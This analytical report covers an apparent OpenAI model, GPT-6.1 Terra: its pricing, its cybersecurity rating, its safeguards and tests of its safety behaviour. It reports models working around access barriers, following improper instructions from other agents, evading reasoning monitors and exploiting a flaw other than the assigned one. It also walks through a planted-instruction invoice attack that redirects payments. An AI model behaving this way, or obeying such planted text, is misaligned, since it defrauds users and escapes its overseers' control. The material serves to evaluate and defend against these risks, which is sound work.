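More is known about the flagship, Astra. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI called it "a very large model" at launch and limited the first release partly to gain time to add computing capacity. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. Terra is presumably much smaller, since it costs a tenth as much. AI companies often train small models on the output of large ones, which could explain how Terra comes close to Astra on computer work, but OpenAI hasn't said it did so here.

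The speed that OpenAI reports for Terra also suggests lower costs, because a model that needs less computation per token usually generates tokens faster on the same chips. But a company can also increase speed by having each chip serve fewer customers at once, which makes each token more expensive to produce.

We can't tell from the price alone why OpenAI cut it, because OpenAI doesn't publish its margin on Terra. The bill for the job of reading 10,000 invoices fell from $108 to $47. If OpenAI's running costs for that job stayed the same, the new price would still cover them if they were below $47, which would mean that OpenAI had been keeping more than 56% of the old price. The cut could therefore reflect lower costs, a smaller profit or a loss.

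Cached input is a little more informative because its price fell the most, by 75%. OpenAI has charged 5% of the input price for cached input since late September. Google charges the same rate for its Gemini 4 models, which came later, but still charges 10% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both companies may have found cheaper ways to store and reuse a prompt, or Google may have matched OpenAI's discount.

OpenAI's prices don't always follow its costs closely. In July, it cut Luna's price by 80% but Terra's by only 20%. The costs of running two models from the same family probably didn't fall by such different amounts, so OpenAI must have had other reasons for at least one of the cuts.

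Limited computing capacity may be another motive. If subscribers move routine work from Astra to Terra, a smaller model, they free up chips for the work that needs Astra. That would explain why OpenAI tells subscribers their plan "goes further" with Terra, even though they pay the same monthly fee whichever model they use.

### How much would usage have to grow?

OpenAI may also have accepted less money per token in the hope of selling far more tokens. To keep revenue the same, usage has to grow by the old price divided by the new one:

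| Work | Usage needed for the same revenue |
|---|---|
| Fresh input only | 2.0 times |
| Output only | 2.4 times |
| Cached input only | 4.0 times |
| Reading invoices | 2.3 times |
| Entering invoices through the screen, 20 rounds each | 2.6 times |

A customer who moves from GPT-6.1 Sol to Terra has to use twice as many tokens for OpenAI's revenue to stay the same, or at least ten times as many if they move from GPT-6 Astra. Terra could therefore become popular and still reduce revenue if most of its users came from OpenAI's more expensive models.

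Keeping profit the same is harder. Suppose the invoice job cost OpenAI $27 to run, so that it made $81 at the old price and $20 at the new one. OpenAI would then need about four times as many jobs to earn the same profit. If the running cost also halved, to $13.50, it would need only 2.4 times as many. Cutting the price to gain volume makes much more sense if costs have fallen too, so evidence for one explanation often supports the other.

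OpenAI has reason to want growth. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report covered in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). OpenAI, however, says its revenue is "rapidly growing". According to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026), it took in $10 billion in the third quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, which means it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it received.

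Neither figure is much evidence about Terra. OpenAI cut the price in the middle of the flat period, which ran from about the end of September to the end of November. OpenAI's managers may have seen growth slowing in October and cut the price in response. The cut may also have contributed to the slowdown, because prices fall at once while customers take months to build new software.

Any such effect was probably small. If API sales of GPT-5.6 Terra had made up 2% of OpenAI's revenue, or $1 billion a year, a 56% price cut with no extra usage would have lowered total revenue by about 1%. OpenAI's loss is even harder to interpret, because a company losing money could raise prices to lose less or cut them to grow faster.

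OpenAI's invoice example also isn't the best support for the idea that it cut the price to increase usage. The old Terra was already much cheaper than a clerk. It cost about 26 cents to enter an invoice, and the new one costs about 10 cents, while a clerk on $30 an hour who takes two minutes costs $1. A firm that hadn't automated the job by October was probably more worried about mistakes than about saving 16 cents an invoice. The lower price matters more for work that nobody would pay a person to do, such as checking every incoming email for a change of delivery address.

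### Did rivals follow?

There is no sign that Google or Anthropic lowered the price of an existing model in response to Terra. Google doubled the prices of Argon and Carbon on 1 December, as EconoTimes' *Google Sets Gemini 4 Carbon API Rates at $4 and $20* (2026) had reported in advance. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November at four times Carbon's introductory price, or $8 and $40.

Google doubled the price of its best models five weeks after Terra's launch, which it probably wouldn't have done if Terra had started a price war. But Google had planned from the start for Carbon's low price to be temporary. Google Cloud customers got it as a rebate, receiving half of their net spending back as credits. OpenAI hasn't described Terra's price as introductory.

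OpenAI next cut the price of its flagship, with GPT-6.2 Astra costing 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says both new models also need fewer output tokens on demanding tasks. Sol's price stayed the same, and Terra's doesn't seem to have changed since launch. OpenAI's price list still had Terra's original rates on 6 November.

Terra will soon look cheaper relative to Google's models, even without another cut. Gemini 3.8 Flash is due to double in price on 1 January 2027, to $1.50 and $7.50. At the same token counts, reading 10,000 invoices costs $47 on Terra, while the cost on Flash will rise from about $37 in December to about $74 in January. Google also plans to charge for cache writes on Hydrogen from 12 January, at 1.25 times the input price, the same multiple OpenAI charges for its 30-minute cache.

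## Why does a mid-tier model have OpenAI's highest cybersecurity rating?

OpenAI rates a model's dangerous abilities regardless of its price or tier. It released its first model with the top cybersecurity rating, Critical, on 3 September. Less than eight weeks later it gave the same rating to GPT-6.1 Terra, which costs a tenth as much per token. The rating describes what a model can do without its restrictions, so it doesn't mean that any customer can use Terra to carry out cyberattacks.

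### What do High and Critical mean?

The ratings come from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI first published it in December 2023, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The framework tracks three areas: biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to do AI research). In each area, a model can reach High, Critical or neither.

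In the cybersecurity definitions, an exploit is a working method of using a software flaw to gain unauthorized access. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, so there is no fix yet. A hardened system is one with strong protections.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines a High model as one that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

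- Without human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits, "of all severity levels", for many critical systems that are hardened and in real use.
- Given only a broad goal, it can plan and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets".

The line between High and Critical isn't sharp. In OpenAI's earlier post *strengthening cyber resilience*, High already included models that can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems. To be rated Critical, a model must also be able to do this across many such systems without human guidance.

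A Critical rating requires stronger safeguards, starting while the model is still in development. OpenAI can still release the model once it decides that these safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm enough. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decides, so the company that sells the model also judges whether it is safe to release.

### How the ratings changed

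OpenAI's models improved quickly at hacking exercises in late 2025. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on one in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. These are the ratings since July:

| Model | Release in 2026 | Launch price per million input tokens | Cybersecurity rating |
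|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9 July | $2.50 | High |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | $10.00 | Critical |
| GPT-6 Sol | 22 September | $2.00 | High |
| GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | $0.10 | High |
| **GPT-6.1 Terra** | **26 October** | **$1.00** | **Critical** |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | $8.00 | Critical |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November | $2.00 | Critical |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains why the old Terra was rated only High. The model could find flaws and pieces of exploits, but in testing it couldn't carry out a whole attack on a hardened target by itself.

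GPT-6 Sol cost twice as much as GPT-6.1 Terra but got a lower cybersecurity rating, so price is a poor guide to a model's rating. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the November ratings from OpenAI's system card, and they suggest that Terra wasn't an exception. Sol's rating rose from High to Critical in eight weeks with no change in price.

### How did Astra reach Critical?

OpenAI ran Astra, and later GPT-6 Sol and Luna, through several automated tests. Here are four of them:

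| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: exploit known flaws in a browser component | 100% | 81.7% | 43.4% |
| The same with recently disclosed flaws | 31.5% | 5.5% | 0% |
| SEC-bench Pro: find flaws in browser components | 85.4% | 66.3% | 34.2% |
| Sandbox Bench: exploit software like that in OpenAI's own systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 | 1 of 22 |

The perfect score on ExploitBench overstates Astra's ability. OpenAI found that Astra sometimes recalled old flaws from its training, and in one case it exploited a recalled flaw instead of the one in the task. OpenAI therefore built the second version from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra's score fell by more than two-thirds on that version, but it also found and exploited two flaws that nobody had reported.

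OpenAI's experts then gave Astra a browser and an operating-system kernel to attack in a lab. They supervised it for safety but weren't allowed to offer ideas. Astra took 29 hours to build a working exploit for the browser. The experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the exploit to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained higher privileges on the operating system within 12 hours. These results match the first condition for Critical quite closely, except that the condition refers to "many" targets and Astra attacked only two.

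In a less clear-cut outside test, the security lab Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra didn't succeed against any fully hardened target or solve any of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular and OpenAI may mean different things by "hardened". Still, Astra seems close to the threshold rather than far beyond it.

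### Did Terra earn the rating itself?

Terra's Critical rating doesn't by itself show that it passed the same tests as Astra. OpenAI sometimes acts before it has a clear result, as on 7 August, when it announced that it couldn't rule out Critical for Astra and tightened security while testing continued. It also sometimes judges one model by another's results. For example, it didn't test GPT-6 Luna separately for Critical biological capability, because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the tests for High.

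Terra's rating could therefore rest on its own results, on caution, or on both. It probably doesn't rest on family membership alone, because GPT-6 Sol and Luna had the same types of training data as Astra, and OpenAI still rated them only High after looking at their scores. My best guess is that Terra did well enough on at least some tests that OpenAI couldn't confidently rate it below Critical.

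OpenAI's addendum for Terra includes a test based on difficult problems from ExploitGym, a benchmark of exploit development. The test measures whether the model leaves a tempting off-limits target alone, so a good result is evidence of restraint rather than skill at developing exploits.

In the other two areas, Terra is probably rated High for biology and chemistry and below High for self-improvement. GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Sol all have that combination. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that reaches High for self-improvement.

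### What do the safeguards block?

The safeguards greatly affect what a customer can do with Astra. When OpenAI asked the standard version to create proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw is real, it completed 2.4% of the tasks. The version for vetted users, which has fewer restrictions, completed 92%. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) notes that the company's published exploit results also reflect vetted access, not the version ordinary customers get.

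OpenAI uses several layers of protection for Astra:

- **Refusal training.** Astra learns to turn down harmful requests, including ones that a user has disguised. For accounts that look risky, OpenAI can switch on a stricter setting that also refuses most work with both defensive and offensive uses.
- **Misuse classifiers.** A fast classifier looks for conversations about cybersecurity or biology and passes them to a slower model, which blocks dangerous answers. Other classifiers watch the model's internal activity as it writes and can pause the answer for a check.
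- **Misalignment monitoring.** A separate system reads the agent's reasoning and actions for signs that it is doing something its user didn't ask for, such as deleting data. It can pause or end the task.
- **Account checks.** OpenAI looks for patterns across an account's conversations, since an attacker can split a harmful job into harmless-looking pieces. It can restrict or ban the account.
- **Trusted access.** Under OpenAI's Daybreak programme, vetted defenders can do more advanced security work. Daybreak Blue is for defence, and Daybreak Red is for offensive-style work such as authorized break-in tests.

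Even Daybreak Blue has limits. Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a broader test of advanced cyber work, much of which the programme does not allow.

### Which safeguards apply to Terra?

OpenAI matches safeguards to ratings: GPT-6 Sol and Luna, both rated High, got the same safeguards as the GPT-5.6 models. By that logic, Terra needs safeguards that meet the standard OpenAI set for Astra. According to the addendum, OpenAI tested whether Terra itself resists jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around refusal training) and respects warnings. Those tests cover the model's behavior, so they can't show how well the systems around it work.

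OpenAI also has to train some safeguards, the classifiers that read a model's internal activity, separately for each model because patterns of activity differ between models. GPT-5.6 Terra had these classifiers too.

Misalignment monitoring should work fairly well for Terra if OpenAI applies it as it does to Astra. Astra's monitor doesn't cover the older Chat Completions API, but Terra can't call tools there anyway. But in the newer Responses API, if a developer sends each request without linking it to the previous ones, the monitor can raise an alert but can't analyze the whole task or pause it automatically.

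Terra, unlike Astra, has a "none" setting for reasoning effort. At that setting, a monitor that normally reads the model's reasoning has to rely on its actions alone. This may matter little for invoices, where a wrong payment is visible in the action itself, but it could matter more when the purpose of an action is unclear.

Customers should expect some false alarms. OpenAI warned before Astra's launch that the safeguards might stop legitimate work, including long agent tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Users may be able to review what happened and continue in ChatGPT and Codex, but a task run through the API stops. A firm that enters invoices through the API should check whether the last one was saved before restarting the job, to avoid entering it twice.

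### Does a low price make the risk worse?

A low price lets people make more attempts for the same money. On OpenAI's test with recently disclosed flaws, Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time and GPT-6 Sol 5.5%, but Sol cost a fifth as much per token. If each attempt used the same number of tokens, a success would cost about 15% more with Sol than with Astra. At Terra's price, a model would need a success rate of about 3% to match Astra's cost per success.

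This calculation assumes that failures are partly luck. If a problem is beyond a model's ability, a thousand cheap attempts won't solve it. OpenAI also checks accounts for repeated attempts. But the example shows why OpenAI can't treat a cheap model as safe just because it is somewhat less capable.

More traffic also makes filtering harder. Suppose customers run 10 million tasks a day and 1,000 of them are attacks. A filter that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly stops 0.1% of everything else would miss 10 attacks and stop about 10,000 harmless tasks, so about ten of every eleven tasks it stopped would be harmless. If a lower price brought ten times the traffic with the same mix, the filter would miss 100 attacks a day with the same accuracy.

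OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that monitoring all of Astra's tool use takes significant computing power. If checking a task cost 5 cents, it would add 5% to the cost of a $1 task on Astra but 50% to a 10-cent task on Terra. So OpenAI has more reason to cut monitoring costs on Terra, though I know of no evidence that it has.

### The case for broad release

OpenAI made its main argument for broad access in July, when it released the GPT-5.6 models. It said broad access would improve security because the models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. Defenders could use them to repair software before attackers got equally good tools.

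Terra's low price makes this argument stronger for defenders with little money, such as the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software. The input cost of reading 10 million tokens of code once is about $10 on Terra and $100 on GPT-6 Astra.

Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that a specialized version of OpenAI's Astra found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, rated high severity. Mozilla has fixed many of them.

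But GPT-6 Cyber is weak evidence for broad release. Although it has the same Critical rating as Terra, OpenAI restricts it far more tightly, to approved Daybreak Red customers. The Firefox result mainly supports giving strong tools to vetted defenders.

The July argument is also weaker now. OpenAI warned at the time that the defenders' advantage might shrink as models got better at attacking, and two months later Astra was building working exploits by itself. The case for releasing a Critical model broadly depends much more on whether its safeguards work.

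### The case against

Transformer, a publication that covers AI, called Astra's launch irresponsible. It argued that OpenAI was releasing a model with dangerous hacking abilities just as the company was losing its ability to monitor what its models were thinking. OpenAI's own tests support part of this argument. Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and can sometimes evade monitors when testers tell it to.

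Tomek Korbak, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was "deeply worried" by the decline and that this kind of monitoring had no good substitute. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, promised to hold back further scaling if monitoring worsened past a certain level. Transformer replied that nobody outside OpenAI knows what that level is.

Mowshowitz criticized GPT-6.2 Astra on similar grounds in November, writing that OpenAI didn't seem to have a plan to fix the problem. He conceded that monitors could still catch particular sabotage or escape attempts when they had access to a model's actions as well as its reasoning.

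These critics were writing about Astra models, and their concern may apply less to Terra. In one comparison, GPT-6 Sol controlled its reasoning as instructed in 23% of cases and Astra in 61%. If Terra is more like Sol, its reasoning, when it reasons at all, is a more reliable guide to what it is doing than Astra's.

The critics' argument is also mostly about what a model might do without permission. Misuse by customers is a separate risk, which a low price affects more directly. Better monitoring of Terra's reasoning wouldn't help much against a patient attacker who splits a job into innocent-looking requests from several accounts.

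A slower release is the obvious compromise. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first, and Anthropic sorts cybersecurity customers into three access tiers. With Astra, OpenAI at first let only a small group of testers do advanced cybersecurity work. A limit like that can coexist with a wide release, and Terra went to developers and paying subscribers on launch day. By then, OpenAI had run Astra in public for more than seven weeks, which gave it some experience with the safeguards. But Astra's customers were paying ten times as much per token, so that experience is weak evidence of how well the safeguards will work at the volume of traffic that Terra's price is meant to attract.

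## How does it handle harmful requests and planted instructions?

GPT-6.1 Terra's main job is to read screens and documents that other people wrote, and some of those people will plant instructions in them to try to take control of it. No OpenAI model resists every attempt. In OpenAI's tests, about 0.2% of planted instructions worked on GPT-6 Astra and almost 3% on GPT-6 Sol. A firm should therefore set Terra up so that one successful attack can't do much damage.

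### Why Terra's card is an addendum

OpenAI published Terra's safety tests as an addendum to the Astra card because that card already explains how most of the tests work and there was no GPT-6 Terra card to extend. In September, OpenAI similarly covered GPT-6 Sol and Luna in an appendix to the same card.

GPT-6.1 Terra shares a card with other models, but the scores below are for Astra, GPT-6 Sol and the GPT-5.6 models. They give an idea of what to expect from Terra but don't measure it.

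OpenAI warns that scores from different cards generally aren't comparable, because its policies, graders and test questions change. It also corrected the health results within the Astra card in September, after it found a misconfigured test. The safest comparison is between models in the same table.

### Harmful requests

OpenAI's main test of harmful requests uses conversations modelled on difficult ones from real use. It measures the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's answer and actions stay within OpenAI's safety policies. For example, if a user asked how to change the bank details on another company's invoice, a refusal or an explanation of how firms detect this kind of fraud would pass, but instructions for editing the file would fail.

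OpenAI also tests whether the model refuses legitimate requests, such as a clerk asking what a forged invoice looks like, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests. Astra did better than the GPT-5.6 models on both tests.

OpenAI built this test around cases that its existing models handled badly, because its older tests had become so easy that they no longer separated good models from better ones. It runs the test without the filters and monitors that protect the public service, since these can hide a change in the model itself. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 10% of the prompts and a filter stops nine in ten of those answers, so that users see a failure rate of 1%. If the next model failed twice as often, the visible rate would rise only to 2%, and a small test could miss the difference.

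Both choices make the scores look worse than they would in everyday use, so a safe completion rate of 90% wouldn't mean that one in ten ordinary answers is harmful.

OpenAI has several variations on this test:

| Test | What it examines | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden intent | Conversations about self-harm or violence in which typically no single message reveals the danger | Better |
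| Users under 18 | Stricter rules in six areas, including eating disorders, self-harm and age-restricted goods | Better in all six |
| Agent tasks | The actions a model takes, as well as its final answer | Better |
| Images | Forbidden requests that combine a picture with text | Generally better, slightly worse on hate |

The only drop OpenAI mentions for Astra in these tests, on hateful images, was too small to be statistically significant.

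The agent test is the most relevant to Terra. An agent could send a fraudulent invoice and then say in its final message that it can't help with fraud. It would get full marks on a test based only on that message.

The image test also matters more for Terra than for a model that mostly handles text, because a harmless question like "How do I make this?" becomes harmful when someone attaches a photo of a bomb. The under-18 test probably matters less, since Terra isn't available in ChatGPT's ordinary conversation window, where most teenagers would use an OpenAI model, but it could still matter to a developer who builds a homework app on Terra. Unlike the main test, the under-18 test runs with OpenAI's protections for teenagers in place.

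### Health and mental health

HealthBench is OpenAI's public test of health answers, and HealthBench Professional is the version for clinicians' work. Long answers can score higher just because they have more chances to include something the grader rewards, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points on the professional version for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.6 Terra's answers averaged 3,618 characters, which lowered its score from 62.4 to 57.7. Astra wrote shorter answers and scored 64.7. On the other three versions, Astra led GPT-5.6 Terra by less than four points.

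To test how the model handles mental health, OpenAI simulates long conversations with a difficult user and measures the share of the model's messages that follow OpenAI's policies. Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. Even if 99% of messages were safe, only about 61% of 50-reply conversations would have no failures, assuming failures were independent. Real failures probably cluster in a few conversations, which would make that share higher.

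The addendum also includes MentalHealthBench, a newer test that wasn't among the health tests in the Astra card. OpenAI's October safety update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), includes it too.

### Jailbreaks

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks covers biology, violence and cybersecurity. OpenAI had AI attackers write the prompts to jailbreak earlier GPT models.

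This makes the test unfair to older models, as OpenAI acknowledges, so part of any lead GPT-6.1 Terra has over GPT-5.6 Terra on this set will come from the choice of prompts.

A second problem is that a model may learn to recognize the style of the attackers it trained against. To check for this, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that it hadn't used to generate training data. Astra still refused at high rates.

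OpenAI also tests Astra against attackers that hold a conversation, study the model's answers and change their approach. If the attacker gets 100 attempts, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. Assuming the attempts are independent, a model that resists 99% of them would pass about 37% of the time, and one that resists 99.9% would pass about 90% of the time. Astra did better than earlier models. OpenAI's October update for GPT-6 Sol and Luna has a separate section for this test, but Terra's addendum doesn't.

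### How do planted instructions work?

OpenAI distinguishes two kinds of prompt injection. In a direct attack, the user tries to override the instructions of the company that set up the model. For example, a customer might tell an airline's chatbot to ignore its refund limit. In an indirect attack, someone else hides instructions in material the model reads while working for the user.

Terra is more exposed to indirect attacks. Here is how one might work against a firm that uses it to enter invoices:

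1. A criminal emails an invoice that appears to come from Northgate Paper, a real supplier. A line in small print tells any accounts assistant to update the supplier's bank details before saving.
2. Terra receives a picture of the invoice, including the small print, along with the firm's instructions.
3. Terra treats the line as part of its job, opens the supplier's record and replaces the account number.
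4. The invoice total is correct, so nothing looks wrong. The firm's next payment to Northgate goes to the criminal.

The model needs the amount, the date and the supplier's name from the invoice, so it can't ignore the whole document. It has to use the text as information without following any instructions in it. Direct attacks are easier to resist because the model receives the company's instructions and the user's messages separately, so it can give priority to the company's.

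Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, illustrates the danger of planted instructions with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract data without the user doing anything.

### GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI needs so many attacks to train and test its models that people can't write them fast enough. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes the solution, a model trained to find weaknesses in other models. GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which an attacker and a defender improve by competing with each other. OpenAI then uses such attacks to train new models to resist malicious instructions while still finishing the user's legitimate task.

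GPT-Red also supplies the attacks for OpenAI's own injection tests, where direct attacks now almost never work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives a failure rate of about 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate for both Astra and GPT-6 Sol is about 0.01%.

Indirect attacks work far more often. The last two columns of this table show what the rates would mean for a million attacks, and for a firm that receives ten malicious invoices, if each attack had the same independent chance of success:

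| Model | Indirect attacks that succeed | Successes in a million attacks | Chance that at least one of ten succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 37,700 | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 33,200 | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 29,400 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 2.87% | 28,700 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% | 2,100 | 2% |

Even a failure rate of 0.2% would let through about 2,000 of every million attacks. That is a lot if each one empties a company's bank account, though few firms will ever receive more than a handful of malicious invoices.

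The table also shows that neither price nor family predicts the failure rate well, so Astra's score is a poor guide to Terra's. In the GPT-5.6 family, the cheaper models resisted slightly better than the flagship. In the GPT-6 family, Sol failed about 14 times as often as Astra, although OpenAI may have changed the test between September and October. For a customer replacing GPT-5.6 Terra, the new model is an improvement only if it fails less than 3.32% of the time.

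### Gray Swan's outside test

OpenAI trains its models to resist GPT-Red and then tests them with GPT-Red, so the scores could partly reflect familiarity with one attacker. Gray Swan, an outside company that tests AI systems by attacking them, tried 1,810 selected indirect attacks on Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in coding, computer use and other work with tools. The attacks were meant to cause harm such as data theft or unauthorized payments.

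OpenAI reports that Gray Swan estimated an attack success rate of 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol, with 15 attempts per scenario. These rates are much higher than OpenAI's, partly because the attacker needs only one success in 15 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the rate per attempt would be about 0.6% for Astra and about 2.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

On that rough basis, Astra is about 3.5 times as resistant as GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 18 times in OpenAI's own test. Gray Swan tested Astra with safeguards enabled, so disabled safeguards don't explain the lower gain. Some of Astra's progress may be specific to attacks like GPT-Red's, and Gray Swan's selected attacks may also be harder. Either way, Astra has improved, but probably by less than OpenAI reports.

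### Can an attacker just keep trying?

Average rates can also understate the risk, because attackers can test many versions on their own account and use only the one that works best. Reading an invoice costs about half a cent on Terra. If 0.2% of planted instructions worked, a criminal would need about 500 tries to find a successful one, at a cost of roughly $2.35. The criminal could then put the same text in thousands of invoices.

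It wouldn't work every time. Each firm gives the model different instructions and uses different software, and OpenAI may notice an account that keeps testing attacks. But a firm's risk per malicious invoice may still be higher than the average in a test.

The better protection is to limit what a successful attack can achieve. In the Northgate example, a person approving each payment would see the right supplier and the right amount, so approval alone isn't enough. The firm should also stop Terra from editing bank details, or have someone confirm each change by calling the supplier on a number already on file, rather than the one on the invoice.

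## Does it keep to the limits it is given?

GPT-6.1 Terra probably keeps to its limits better than GPT-5.6 Terra, but not as well as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says the new Terra is more reliable than the old one at staying within the scope of a task and disclosing problems. But Wheatley reports that it violated restrictions in nearly 30% of simulated runs, and took unauthorized actions in 13.75% of cases after coming across messages from other AI agents.

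OpenAI's claim and the percentages can both be true, because the claim compares two models and the percentages describe only the new one. The percentages also come from OpenAI. Whether 30% is good or bad depends on what the test involved and how other models did on it.

### What does the 30% figure measure?

Wheatley doesn't name the test, but his description best fits Respecting Warnings, a test in OpenAI's addendum for Terra that is explained in the Astra card. The model is working in a simulated office and has just run into a barrier, such as an "access denied" error or a content policy. It passes if it respects the barrier and fails if it looks for another way to do what the barrier was meant to prevent.

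Suppose Terra can't add a new supplier in the accounting program because its account lacks permission. If Terra reports this to the clerk, it passes. If it adds the supplier through a colleague's account that happens to be open, it fails, even if the clerk is pleased with the result.

At max effort, GPT-5.6 Sol, the summer's flagship, failed in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. If Terra's 30% comes from this test, Terra is much closer to Astra than to Sol.

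Every run in the test starts at a barrier, so the rate is the share of barriers a model works around, not a share of all its work. If Terra met a barrier on 2% of 10,000 invoices and worked around 30% of those barriers, it would break a restriction on 60 invoices, or 0.6% of the total. Most of the situations are also low-stakes, and OpenAI runs the test without the safeguards that would probably stop many of the workarounds in real use.

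The match with this test is an inference. If the 30% came from another of OpenAI's tests of restrictions, Respecting Auto-Review, it would be a serious step backward, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed that test only 5% of the time. OpenAI also updated some of its alignment tests on 22 September, so Terra may have taken a different version from the one that produced the 64% and 19%.

### What does the 13.75% figure measure?

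The second figure is easier to interpret because one test in the Astra card covers this exact situation. The test follows a real incident this summer involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR (2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had discovered a way to communicate.

In the test, an agent has a browsing task but no internet connection. It can reach only a simulated message board, which OpenAI has filled with messages encouraging it to act improperly, for example by disclosing private information or approving unauthorized access. Finding the board doesn't count as a failure, but following those instructions does.

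| What the model did | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Found the message board | At least 97.5% | At least 97.5% |
| Engaged with it | 84% | 27% |
| Followed the improper instructions | 52% | 0% |

If Wheatley's figure belongs in the last row, Terra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol and clearly worse than Astra. The exact rate is less certain. A result of 13.75% requires at least 80 runs, and with 11 failures in 80, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 23%. With 55 failures in 400 runs, the range would be about 11% to 17%. Even with only 80 runs per model, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between Terra and Astra less than one time in a thousand.

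What Wheatley calls "use cases" are probably test runs, and OpenAI revised the test repeatedly to provoke this behavior. The 13.75% figure is therefore not the rate at which Terra takes unauthorized actions in customers' jobs. An agent that only enters invoices may never deal with another agent. The risk is more realistic for one that handles email, since a supplier may have its own AI agent answering messages. That agent might reply that the two firms have agreed on early payment, and Terra would have to check this with someone at its own firm.

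A model can also look for other agents to contact. In a sample of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts at difficult hacking problems, 43% included some speculation about whether other agents were around and how to contact them. Astra considered contacting other agents in under 4% of cases and arguably tried to in 0.2%.

### How did the old Terra behave at work?

Wheatley gives no rates for GPT-5.6 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol on either test, but OpenAI included GPT-5.6 Terra in a broader test of office work, set in simulated programs for email, messaging, browsing, project management and sales. The tasks contain traps, such as ambiguous instructions and records that look alike, but each can be completed safely. A run fails if it ends in harm the user didn't want.

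OpenAI ran the test with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions that tells the agent when to stop and get the user's approval, for instance before a purchase:

| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Terra, no policy | GPT-5.6 Terra, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall** | **13.5%** | **5.7%** | **3.4%** | **3.0%** |
| Unauthorized transaction | 24.6% | 4.6% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
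| Unauthorized message to an outsider | 10.6% | 6.6% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data leak | 9.6% | 4.6% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Weakened security | 4.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Circumvented restriction | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Some rates are higher than the overall rate, presumably because each one covers only the tasks in which that outcome could occur.

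The policy cut the old Terra's unauthorized transactions by about four-fifths but helped much less with messages to outsiders. Users get the policy by default, but a firm that builds its own agent through the API should include something similar in the agent's instructions. Even with the policy, the failure rate is several percent on these deliberately difficult tasks, so a firm shouldn't rely on the policy alone for payments.

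### Is the new Terra better than the old one?

These results also help to estimate how GPT-5.6 Terra would have done on the other two tests. Without the confirmation policy, its overall failure rate was 72% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, and in every category its rate was at least 58% of Sol's. If it had also failed 72% as often as Sol on the other two tests, its failure rates would have been about 46% on warnings and 37% on messages from other agents. GPT-6.1 Terra's reported rates are well below these, at nearly 30% and 13.75%.

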